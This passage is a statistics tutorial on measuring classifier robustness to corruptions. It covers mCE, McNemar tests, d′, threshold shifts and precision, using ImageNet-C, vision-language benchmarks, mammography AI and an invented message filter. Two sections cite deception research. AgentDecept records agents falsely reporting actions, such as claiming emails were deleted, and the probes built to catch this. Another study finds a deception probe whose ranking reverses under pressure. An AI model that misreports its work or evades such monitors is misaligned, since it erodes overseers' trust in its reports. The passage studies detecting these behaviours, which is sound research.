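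### ImageNet-C and the AlexNet yardstick

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and the best-known way of normalising degradation. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five severities, so there are 75 altered versions of each image.

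Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's error by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), which researchers usually write as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

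A network can improve its mCE simply by making fewer errors everywhere. To isolate the decline, the relative version subtracts clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

The results for five of the networks were:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
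| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from higher overall accuracy. Some newer designs improved both mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121, for example, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones.

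The conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on the measure. The paper lists AlexNet's raw error for each corruption, and approximate raw errors for the other networks can be calculated from it. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's error was 78.9 percent and ResNet-50's was about 61 percent. The absolute drops in accuracy are 35 and 37 points, in line with the paper's conclusion. But AlexNet lost 63 percent of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 only 49 percent, so robustness improved when measured by relative drop. It got worse when measured by the ratio of corrupted to clean error, which rose from 1.8 to about 2.6.

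Part of the disagreement comes from how much accuracy each network could lose. AlexNet classified 56.5 percent of clean images correctly, so its accuracy could drop by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's could drop by 76.1. Under impulse noise, which resembles scattered coloured dots, AlexNet's error was 92.3 percent, close to the maximum.

Normalising by a fixed reference puts all corruptions on a common scale and lets later researchers compare a new network with old results, but it hides the size of the drop. ResNet-50 lost about 47 points under Gaussian noise and about 23 under JPEG compression. Its relative CE was nevertheless higher for compression (132) than for noise (104), because AlexNet lost only 17 points under compression. A high relative CE means that a network degrades more than AlexNet did under that corruption, but a different corruption may cause the network's largest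 drop.

The choice of reference network also implicitly weights the corruptions. AlexNet lost 13 points under changed brightness and 49 under impulse noise, so an extra point of error under brightness raises a network's relative CE nearly four times as much as one under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the corruption error just the average error rate. But a different reference would change the weights and could change the ranking.

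### When the denominator is small

Ratios become unstable when the quantity underneath is close to zero. VLM-RobustBench, the benchmark of 133 picture alterations, provides an example. Saxena and colleagues divide each model's drop by its visual gain, which is its accuracy with clean pictures minus its accuracy with no picture. The result is the relative corruption error (RCE):

RCE = (A₀ − A_k) / (A₀ − A_no picture) × 100%.

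RCE is the share of above-baseline performance that a model loses when the picture is damaged. The baseline is the model's score when it guesses without the picture, because some scores depend little on the picture. An RCE of 100 percent means that the model does no better with the damaged picture than with no picture.

The ratio works well on MMBench, where the models rely heavily on the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from pictures, and its mean RCE was −6.8 percent. Taken literally, this means that damaging the pictures raised its score by an average of about half a point (6.8 percent of 7.1). The published scores are consistent with a test of 324 questions, so half a point is fewer than two questions. If the model had answered two more questions correctly in the clean run, its mean RCE would have been about +2 percent.

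The highest RCE values are just as sensitive to small changes. The same model had an RCE above 100 percent in two settings, which the paper describes as truly adversarial. Its drop in each was 7.4 points, or 24 questions, only one more than its visual gain of 23 questions. Qwen3-VL-30B lost about 14 points in its hardest setting, but its RCE stayed below 100 percent because its visual gain was 17.0 points.

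Noise in the denominator makes this worse. At least 23 answers must have differed in correctness between the clean run and the run without pictures, so the standard error of the visual gain is at least 1.4 points. The true gain could easily be 5 or 9 points, which would change every RCE for that model.

The choice of measure also affects how models rank. Qwen3-VL-4B is the most robust of the nine models on MMMU-Pro by mean RCE but sixth by mCE, which Saxena and colleagues also computed, with Molmo2-8B as the reference. InternVL3.5-8B is third by mCE and eighth by RCE. mCE rewards low error, while RCE rewards small losses relative to what pictures contribute. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only one may draw the wrong conclusion.

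The denominator is negative when a model does worse than the baseline even on clean data, so it has no above-baseline performance to lose. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on assigning mammograms to standard assessment categories. In one dataset, the best model was right 42.4 percent of the time, while always giving the most common category would have been right 59.4 percent of the time. The message filter would also fall below its baseline if only 5 percent of messages broke the rules. With unchanged error rates, its accuracy would be 94.75 percent, compared with 95 percent for letting everything through.

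The error ratio has a similar weakness for very accurate classifiers. If a classifier makes one error in 1,000 items on clean data and four in 1,000 under a test condition, its error rate quadruples because of three more errors. Publishing the underlying counts alongside any ratio lets readers see when a large ratio comes from a few errors.

### Broken and repaired messages

Matching each message's clean result with its paraphrased one splits the drop of 4.8 points into new errors and corrections:

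| | Right when paraphrased | Wrong when paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 877 | 63 |
| Wrong when clean | 15 | 45 |

Paraphrasing broke 63 messages that the filter had classified correctly and repaired 15 that it had got wrong, which leaves the 48 extra errors.

These counts are enough to work out the standard error of the drop. Give each broken message a value of +1, each repaired message −1 and every other message 0. The average value is (63 − 15)/1,000 = 0.048, which is the drop. The average of the squared values is (63 + 15)/1,000 = 0.078, because both +1 and −1 square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

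0.078 − 0.048² = 0.0757.

Dividing by 1,000 messages and taking the square root gives a paired standard error of 0.0087, or 0.87 points.

With two separate batches of 1,000 messages, the standard error would be

√[(0.94 × 0.06 + 0.892 × 0.108) / 1,000] = 0.0124, or 1.24 points.

The 95 percent interval for the drop is 3.1 to 6.5 points with pairing and 2.4 to 7.2 without. Separate batches would need about 2,000 messages each to match the paired test's precision.

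The paired standard error cannot be calculated from the two error totals alone. It could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.29 points, depending on how many messages went from correct to incorrect and how many went from incorrect to correct.

The other measures also have intervals. A standard formula for paired ratios gives an interval of about 1.45 to 2.2 for the error ratio of 1.8. The share of above-baseline performance lost, 34 percent, has an interval of roughly 23 to 46 percent, even with the baseline fixed at exactly 80 percent. An analyst can also bootstrap all the measures by resampling the rows of the item-by-condition table, which avoids the need for a separate formula for each.

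### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether a drop could be chance. If paraphrasing made no difference to accuracy, a message whose result changed would be equally likely to break or to be repaired. The 78 changed messages should then split about 39 to 39. With b broken and c repaired, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 48² / 78 = 29.5.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and one as high as 29.5 less than once in a million. The formula leaves out the 922 messages whose result stayed the same because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs on which both measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. That paper applies a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring. Here the correction lowers the statistic to 28.3.

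The choice of version matters when few items change. Suppose a milder alteration breaks nine messages and repairs two. The plain formula gives a p-value of 0.035 and the corrected one 0.07. The exact test treats the 11 changes as coin flips and gives 0.065. A compromise called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.039. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the drop is significant only under the plain formula and the mid-p test.

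Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared these versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They found the exact test too conservative and favour the mid-p test and the plain formula. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* follows this advice by switching to mid-p when fewer than 20 items change. The analyst should choose the version before seeing the data, because the four p-values for the same 11 messages fall on both sides of the cut-off.

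A small p-value does not measure the size of the drop. On a million messages, a loss of a tenth of a point could be highly significant and make no practical difference. A large p-value does not show that predictions stayed the same, because breaks and repairs can cancel out. The interval and the two flip counts therefore belong next to the test result.

### Related items, repeated runs and missing answers

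The paired standard error understates the noise if many messages come from the same conversations, because the rows are then not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered version. With dᵢ as the +1, −1 or 0 for message i and d̄ as the average, the analyst first adds up dᵢ − d̄ within each conversation, then squares these sums:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over conversations (Σ within the conversation (dᵢ − d̄))² ].

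Messages that fail together produce large sums, which increase the standard error. The effect can be substantial even for a single average score. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Language models add a further source of noise, because many of them choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, reports that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. A right-to-wrong flip might therefore have nothing to do with the typos. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. For a filter built on a language model, this means running the clean condition twice and counting the flips.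 Only flips beyond that number are evidence that the alteration had an effect.

Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant without pairing, or about 8 points with pairing. With both pairing and averaged answers, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

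Missing answers cause a different kind of error. A model may return no usable verdict on a garbled message, and if that message is left out of only one column, the two columns no longer cover the same messages. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) compared a fact-checking model with a fine-tuned version on 750 claims. The original gave no usable verdict on 281 of them, while the fine-tuned version always gave one. When each model was scored only on its own usable verdicts, the fine-tuned version looked 2.11 points worse. On the 469 claims that both models answered, it was 1.07 points worse, with an interval from −3.60 to +1.46. Similarly, if the message filter gives no verdict on its hardest messages once they contain typos, its accuracy on the rest could appear to rise.

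### BENCH-C: flips, and gains from damage

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Sui, Li and colleagues applied paired analysis on a large scale. Their test set, BENCH-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They damaged each picture in 19 ways, at five severities each, and tested 13 models on the resulting 80,655 altered items.

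Averaged over models and settings, 39.9 percent of answers were right on both the clean and the damaged picture, and 43.2 percent were wrong on both. Damage turned 12.0 percent of answers from right to wrong and 4.8 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.2 points. More than a quarter of the changed answers therefore went from wrong to right. These rates do not describe pictures in general, because Sui and colleagues chose the 849 questions from a pool of 4,000 partly for their sensitivity to damage.

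Qwen2.5-VL had both the highest clean accuracy, 66.7 percent, and the highest accuracy on damaged pictures, 55.2 percent. It also had the largest drop, 11.5 points. Falcon2 had the smallest, from 44.1 to 40.0 percent. Much of this contrast follows from the starting points. Across all models, damage broke 23.2 percent of the answers that had been right and repaired 10.0 percent of those that had been wrong. A model with those average rates and Qwen2.5-VL's clean accuracy would lose

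0.232 × 66.7 − 0.100 × 33.3 = 12.1 points.

Qwen2.5-VL's drop is about what would be expected of a typical model that starts with as many correct answers. The same calculation predicts a drop of 4.6 points for Falcon2, close to the actual 4.0.

Sui and colleagues also found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence less reliable. They measured reliability by the distance between a model's confidence in its chosen answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a light blur might turn one wrong answer into a right one with low confidence, but also lower the model's confidence in 60 other right answers from 0.9 to 0.8. Accuracy would rise, but confidence would be further from the outcomes overall.

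The accuracy gains need the same scrutiny as the drops. Testing thirteen models in 95 settings gives 1,235 comparisons, and where an alteration has no effect, chance will produce gains about as often as losses. Saxena and colleagues found gains of less than half a point with a few mild alterations and declined to draw strong conclusions from them.

The confidence measure overlaps heavily with accuracy. When the published changes are weighted by how often each kind of outcome occurred, more than 90 percent of the average deterioration comes from answers that flipped between right and wrong. Among answers that stayed right, confidence fell by only about 0.02, and some loss of confidence is reasonable when the picture is blurred. Sui and colleagues' combined robustness score, which uses this measure, ranks the models in much the same order as the plain drop does, with no model moving more than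 two places.

A study of text gives stronger evidence that probabilities can reveal damage before accuracy does. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 3,360 French test items in their original form and with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. At the higher of two intensities, with 5 to 10 percent of the words altered, accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. They tested the differences with a paired bootstrap that resampled whole groups of related items. For Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the six, accuracy fell from 80.65 to 79.97 percent, which was not significant, but the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose significantly from 0.276 to 0.289.

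## False positives and false negatives in each condition

A condition can raise a classifier's errors by shifting all the scores up or down while the threshold stays fixed, or by bringing the scores of positive and negative items closer together. A new threshold can correct the shift but not the loss of separation, so an analyst needs to know how much each contributes.

### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

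The four sample messages from the invented filter illustrate the difference. Truncation lowers the scores of messages A to D from 0.93, 0.58, 0.12 and 0.64 to 0.35, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.31. All four are now below the threshold of 0.5, so the filter flags none of them. But their order is unchanged, and a threshold of 0.2 would give the same four decisions as on the clean versions, including the false alarm on D. Paraphrase barely changes the scores of A, B and D, but it raises the harmless message C from 0.12 to 0.57, just below the violating message B at 0.61. The gap in which a threshold can separate B from C shrinks from 0.46 to 0.04.

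When the scores are unavailable, the two error rates give a first indication of whether a condition has reduced separability or shifted the scores. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses people who watch for rare signals and miss more of them as time passes. Their false alarms should also rise if they have become worse at telling signals from noise, but fall if they have only become more cautious. Paraphrase raises both the filter's error rates, which suggests lost separability. Typos and truncation raise the FNR and lower the FPR, so the scores must have moved down relative to the threshold, but separability may have fallen as well.

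Mistaking one cause for the other leads to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items late in a shift. This is usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty. Remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead stopped seeing the faults.

### Measuring the two effects

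Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides a separate measure for each effect. Let H be the true-positive rate and F the FPR. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Separability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and the criterion c are then

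d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The formulas assume that the scores of positive and negative items each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, if necessary after a rescaling that keeps their order. Under that assumption, d′ is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion, c, is the distance from their midpoint to the threshold, both measured in standard deviations. A positive c means the classifier leans towards calling items negative.

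For the clean messages, H is 0.90 and F is 0.05. The average violating message is therefore 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, and the average harmless one is 1.64 below it, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18.

The same assumption links d′ to the AUC. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

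AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The filter's results are:

| Condition | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.28 | −1.64 | 2.93 | 0.18 | 0.981 |
| Typos | 0.67 | −1.75 | 2.43 | 0.54 | 0.957 |
| Paraphrased | 0.92 | −1.34 | 2.26 | 0.21 | 0.945 |
| Truncated | 0.25 | −2.05 | 2.31 | 0.90 | 0.949 |

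Truncation and paraphrase reduced the filter's separability by about the same amount. Each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the difference of 0.05 between them is well within sampling error. The criterion, however, differs greatly between the two conditions. Paraphrase moved the two groups of messages towards each other and barely changed their midpoint. Truncation moved both groups down, the violating messages by about 1.0 standard deviation and the harmless ones by 0.4.

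### What a new threshold would fix

The model also predicts the error rates at other thresholds. Comparing the conditions at the same FPR removes the effect of the score shift:

| Condition | FNR now | FNR at 5% FPR | FNR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Typos | 25% | 22% | 46% |
| Paraphrased | 18% | 27% | 53% |
| Truncated | 40% | 25% | 51% |

At the current threshold, the filter misses more than twice as many truncated messages as paraphrased ones. At an FPR of 5 percent it would miss slightly fewer. Lowering the threshold for truncated messages to that point would cut the misses from 80 to 51 and raise the false alarms from 16 to 40. So about half of the 60 misses that truncation added come from the score shift, and the rest come from lost separability. (Some of the latter are probably messages whose violating sentence was cut off, which no threshold should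 catch.)

The split between misses and false alarms depends on the chosen reference point. If the analyst restored the clean criterion of 0.18 instead of the clean FPR, the filter would make 33 misses and 73 false alarms on truncated messages, almost the same as the 36 and 72 it already makes on paraphrased ones. This change would remove 47 misses but add 57 false alarms, so accuracy would fall slightly. It is worth making only if a miss is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

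### When the model does not fit

A single pair of error rates cannot test the normal assumption, because some d′ and c will fit any pair exactly. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a test that needs several thresholds. The analyst calculates H and F at each one and plots z(H) against z(F). The points should form a straight line with a slope of 1. A different slope means unequal standard deviations, since the slope equals the standard deviation of the negative scores divided by that of the positive ones. The more general formula is then

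AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²)).

Unequal spreads are common. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that responses in human detection experiments often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. When the spreads are unequal, d′ changes whenever the threshold moves, even if the scores stay the same. An analyst who has the scores should therefore count correctly ranked pairs to get the AUC directly. The d′ formula is most useful for published results that give only the two error rates.

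d′ is also hard to estimate when error rates are very low. If the filter raised no false alarms, z(F) would be minus infinity. A common remedy replaces the zero count with half an item, here giving a rate of 0.5/800. But one false alarm instead of none would then change d′ by 0.2, a large effect for one message. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that the two explanations become indistinguishable when false alarms start near zero, because a stricter threshold has almost none left to remove.

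### Threshold transfer in breast screening

A breast screening trial showed a score shift with little sign of lost separability. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system in two British screening services. The system ran alongside the radiologists without influencing patients' care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023.

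The AUC per breast was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the system flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the human reader. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. This put the first service on target, but the second was still more than five points above its human reader.

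Kelly and colleagues had to adjust the thresholds without knowing which women had cancer, so they used the share of flagged cases as a proxy. This share works for false alarms because almost everyone screened is healthy, but it barely reflects misses. Only 0.79 percent of the women had a cancer that screening detected, so the flag rate would have changed by less than a percentage point even if the system had missed all of those cancers. The team expects threshold changes to compensate for moderate shifts, but thinks large changes in how machines produce the images may require retraining.

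Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, examined one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss programme. The algorithm scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Sensitivity plus specificity, which is 100 percent minus the FPR, was highest at a threshold of 23 for all machines together. The last two columns below follow from the published rates and the normal model:

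| Machine | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 76.9% | 2.05 | −0.29 |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 2.07 | −0.28 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 95.4% | 2.09 | 0.64 |

At this threshold, the algorithm missed a third of the cancers on Philips images and a tenth on the others. But it separated cancers from non-cancers almost equally well in both groups, so the difference looks like a shift in scores. The median score was 3 on Philips images, compared with 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE images.

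Blum and colleagues then chose a separate threshold for each machine. At a threshold of 16, sensitivity on Philips images rose to 77.1 percent. They still consider this poor and suggest that the algorithm may have had too little training on Philips images. The published rates are not enough to confirm this. At the separate thresholds, d′ is 2.15 for Philips and 2.32 for Siemens, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 because only 35 women in the Philips group had cancer. The method of choosing thresholds also gave Philips a lower FPR, 8.0 percent compared with 12.4 percent for Siemens. At the Siemens FPR, the model predicts a sensitivity of about 84 percent on Philips images, close to the 87.8 percent on Siemens images. The results at all these thresholds are probably slightly optimistic, because Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one part of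 the data and test them on another.

### What re-tuning requires

Choosing a new threshold for a condition requires labelled items from that condition, with enough from the rarer class. For the British study described in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to select a local threshold. If screening detects cancer in 0.8 percent of women, 10,000 cases include only about 80 detected cancers. The labelled items must also be recent, as the shift between 2016 and 2023 shows.

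The condition must also be identifiable at run time. A mammography system can use the name of the machine, if the image file records it. For the message filter, the site can flag messages it truncated itself, and a spelling checker could give a rough count of typos. But nothing in a paraphrased message shows that an earlier version existed. If the condition is unknown, the site needs one threshold for all messages, and lowering it to catch truncated violations would cause more false alarms on complete messages.

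Setting a separate threshold for a condition may not help, even when the condition is known perfectly. For paraphrased messages, moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Lowering the FPR from 9 to 5 percent would raise misses from 36 to about 54.

### Rare violations and precision

The test set contains far more violations than most discussion sites would. Suppose that only 1 percent of messages break the rules. Of 100,000 clean messages, 1,000 are then violations, and the filter catches 900 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,000 harmless messages, which is 4,950. Precision is therefore 900/5,850, or about 15 percent, although it was 82 percent on the test set. In general, if π is the share of positive items,

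precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

For paraphrased messages, precision is 820/(820 + 8,910), or about 8 percent. Moderators would have to read about twelve flagged messages to find one violation, compared with six or seven when the messages are clean. Precision falls mainly because the FPR rises from 5 to 9 percent. The rise in misses has little effect.

Precision can also improve in a condition where the classifier misses a larger share of the positive cases. Precision would be 23 percent for truncated messages, the highest of the four conditions, even though the filter misses 40 percent of the violations. The mammography algorithm showed the same pattern at its shared threshold. About 8 percent of the flagged Philips images showed cancer, compared with 2.4 percent for Siemens and 1.6 percent for GE, but Philips had by far the highest share of missed cancers.

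If moderators want at least half of the flags to be correct, the site needs a much higher threshold. Under the normal model, the FPR on clean messages would have to fall to about 0.7 percent, and the filter would then catch 68 percent of violations. For paraphrased messages, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.3 percent, and the filter would catch only 32 percent. It would be hard to predict such a large difference from the AUCs of the two conditions, 0.981 and 0.945.

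### A high AUC with poor detection

The AUC can hide this because it averages the true-positive rate over all FPRs, and the range from 0 to 2 percent is only a fiftieth of the total. A classifier that catches no positives at FPRs below 2 percent and all of them above that would still have an AUC of 0.98.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report results close to this extreme in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, and added pressures such as conflicting orders or broken files. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions, and labelled explicit false claims "falsification". In one case, an agent reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails when it had deleted nothing.

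Zhang and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect such claims. They fed the transcripts to a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. On runs by Gemini agents, 37 with falsification and 295 without, the falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979. Its detection rates at strict limits were much less impressive. The last column shows what the equal-variance normal model predicts for the same AUC:

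| FPR limit | Falsifying runs caught | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 71% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 79% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 89% |

Together, the AUC and the normal model would have been badly misleading at the 1 percent limit. But the sample is small, so the 95 percent interval for 7 of 37 is wide, from about 8 to 35 percent.

The two rates also have different units. A run counts as caught if any part of it scores above the threshold, while the FPR limits apply to individual neutral turns, which are single steps by the agent. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2 percent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28 percent of 16-turn runs.

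If the AUC compares whole runs, it suggests that the real figure is much lower. On average, 2.1 percent of the other runs outscore a falsifying run. At the 2 percent limit, the probe misses 16 of the 37 falsifying runs, and every run with a false alarm outscores all 16 missed runs. False alarms can so affect at most about 5 percent of the other runs (0.021 × 37/16). An operator who has to review whole runs would need this rate measured directly.

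### When the ranking is reversed

An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tends to give negative items higher scores than positive ones. In the normal model, d′ is then negative. Sampling noise can cause this when the true AUC is close to 0.5, and so can a coding error that swaps the labels. If neither is responsible, the scores contain information about the class in that condition, but their direction is reversed.

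*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in a deception probe. The researchers trained the probe on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B as it processed factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUC ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model tries to persuade a user, to 0.374, on a set in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows.

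At an AUC of 0.374, a random honest answer outscores a random deceptive one about 63 percent of the time. With about 200 answers in this dataset, chance alone would usually give an AUC within about 0.08 of 0.5. This result is three standard errors below 0.5, which is hard to attribute to noise even though it is the lowest of ten results.

In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and has to answer whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. (Why it did so is a question about what the probe responds to, which error rates cannot answer.)

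Moving the threshold doesn't repair a reversed ranking. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC on the pressure dataset from 0.374 to 0.626 but lower the AUC on the convincing game from 0.984 to 0.016. As with re-tuning, the operator would need to know which condition applies before deciding whether to reverse the scores.

A different probe can do better. Natarajan and colleagues trained 16 probes, each using instructions about a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or giving a convenient but false answer under pressure. The best of them reached 0.697 on the pressure dataset. That figure is somewhat too high because they chose the best probe on the same data, but the choice was fairly stable. In nine of ten random splits of the dataset, the same probe scored highest on the half used for selection. For nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset reached an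 AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest. A probe can thus separate the classes poorly even when the activations contain enough information to separate them.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, every error is a miss for one class and a false positive for another. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) use the class false positive score to measure where errors end up. The score is the number of items wrongly assigned to a class divided by all errors. In the message filter, the score for the "violating" class is 67 percent on both clean messages (40/60) and paraphrased ones (72/108). It is only 17 percent on truncated messages (16/96), because truncation leads the filter to assign most of the misclassified messages to the "harmless" class.

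Medi and colleagues applied the score to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Birds, deer and dogs had the lowest accuracy, but the classifiers mislabelled relatively few other images as one of these animals. They mislabelled many more as cats, and the "cat" class had the highest score under common corruptions such as blur and noise. Accuracy by class alone would not have revealed this problem. Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the classifiers accept a wide range of images as cats, but they did not test this explanation.

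The class false positive score is a share of all errors, so it can stay the same while the number of errors doubles. The full confusion matrix for each condition shows how many errors there are and which classes are mistaken for which. If the classifier mistakes many other classes for one class, subtracting a constant from that class's score before picking the highest-scoring class works much like raising a threshold. If that class is cat, for example, the classifier would label fewer dogs as cats but would also miss more real cats.

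## Listing the most confident errors, and what they turn out to be

An analyst has to read individual items to learn what mistakes a classifier makes in a condition, because error rates and confusion matrices only count them. Few teams can read every error, so teams usually start with the most confident ones, whose scores are furthest on the wrong side of the threshold. On many test sets, a large share of these are label errors, meaning the classifier was right and the recorded answer was wrong.

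### Making the list

For one condition, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the false positives and sort them by score, highest first.
2. Collect the false negatives and sort them by score, lowest first.
3. In each list, merge near-duplicates into one entry. Keep the copy with the most extreme score and note how many copies there were.
4. Keep the first k entries of each list.

On clean messages, the invented filter makes 40 false positives and 20 false negatives. With k = 10, the analyst reads 20 messages, each with its full text, label and score. For an altered condition, the list should also show the clean version of each message next to the altered one.

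False positives and misses are listed separately because their distances from the threshold aren't comparable. With a threshold of 0.9, a false positive can score at most 0.1 above it, while a miss can score up to 0.9 below. A single list sorted by distance would contain almost only misses.

Without the third step, one advertisement posted thirty times could fill the whole list. Searching for identical text finds exact copies but misses versions with a different name or date. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) treat even two copies of the same form with different entries as near-duplicates, which is a sensible rule here too. The number of copies is worth recording because it shows how often the failure occurs in the test set.

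If the classifier is a language model whose scores vary between runs, averaging a few runs before sorting makes an item less likely to top the list by chance.

### Other ways to rank

Many tools rank errors by loss or by margin. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the recorded class. The margin is p minus the probability of the most likely other class. If the filter's score s is treated as a probability, a message labelled harmless has a loss of −log(1 − s) and a margin of 1 − 2s. As s rises, the loss rises and the margin falls, so with two classes both rankings put these errors in the same order as the score does.

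With many classes, ranking errors by loss and ranking them by margin can give different orders. Suppose a classifier gives one image's recorded class a probability of 0.05 and another class 0.90. For a second image, it gives the recorded class 0.02 and the most probable class only 0.10. The second image has the larger loss (3.9 against 3.0), although its prediction is not confident. Ranking by margin puts the confident error first, because the first image's margin is −0.85 and the second's is −0.08.

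The analyst can use the item-by-condition table to make more specific lists. The filter makes 108 errors on paraphrased messages; 63 are new and 45 also occur on the clean versions. The analyst should read the new errors to find out what paraphrasing does, perhaps sorting them by how far the score moved. Harmless message C's score rose from 0.12 to 0.57, so it would be near the top of a list sorted by change but far down one sorted by score.

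Most label errors end up among the 45 persistent errors, since rewording a message doesn't correct its label. New errors may not be real mistakes either, because altering a message can change the right answer. Among truncated messages, the misses with the lowest scores are probably those where the rule-breaking sentence was cut.

All of these lists require labels. When data is unlabelled, a common substitute is reading the items with the least certain scores, but this misses confident errors by design. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tried using disagreement between two classifiers instead. They used NASA's archive of aviation safety reports, which contains both the reporter's own account and a short summary by an analyst. They trained one classifier on the accounts and another on the summaries to predict whether the aircraft was the primary problem,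 and the two disagreed on 11.3 percent of test cases. Selecting cases by disagreement found more errors than selecting the same number of least confident predictions, at every selection size from 1 to 30 percent of cases. The summary exists only after an analyst has processed the report, so the method is better suited to checking finished labels than to screening new reports.

### Why scores from different conditions don't mix

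Truncation lowers most of the filter's scores, so if the analyst pooled all four conditions and sorted by score, truncated messages would account for few of the false positives and many of the misses. The breast-screening algorithm scored Philips images lower than the rest, so a pooled list of its confident false positives would likewise contain few Philips images, whatever its weaknesses on them.

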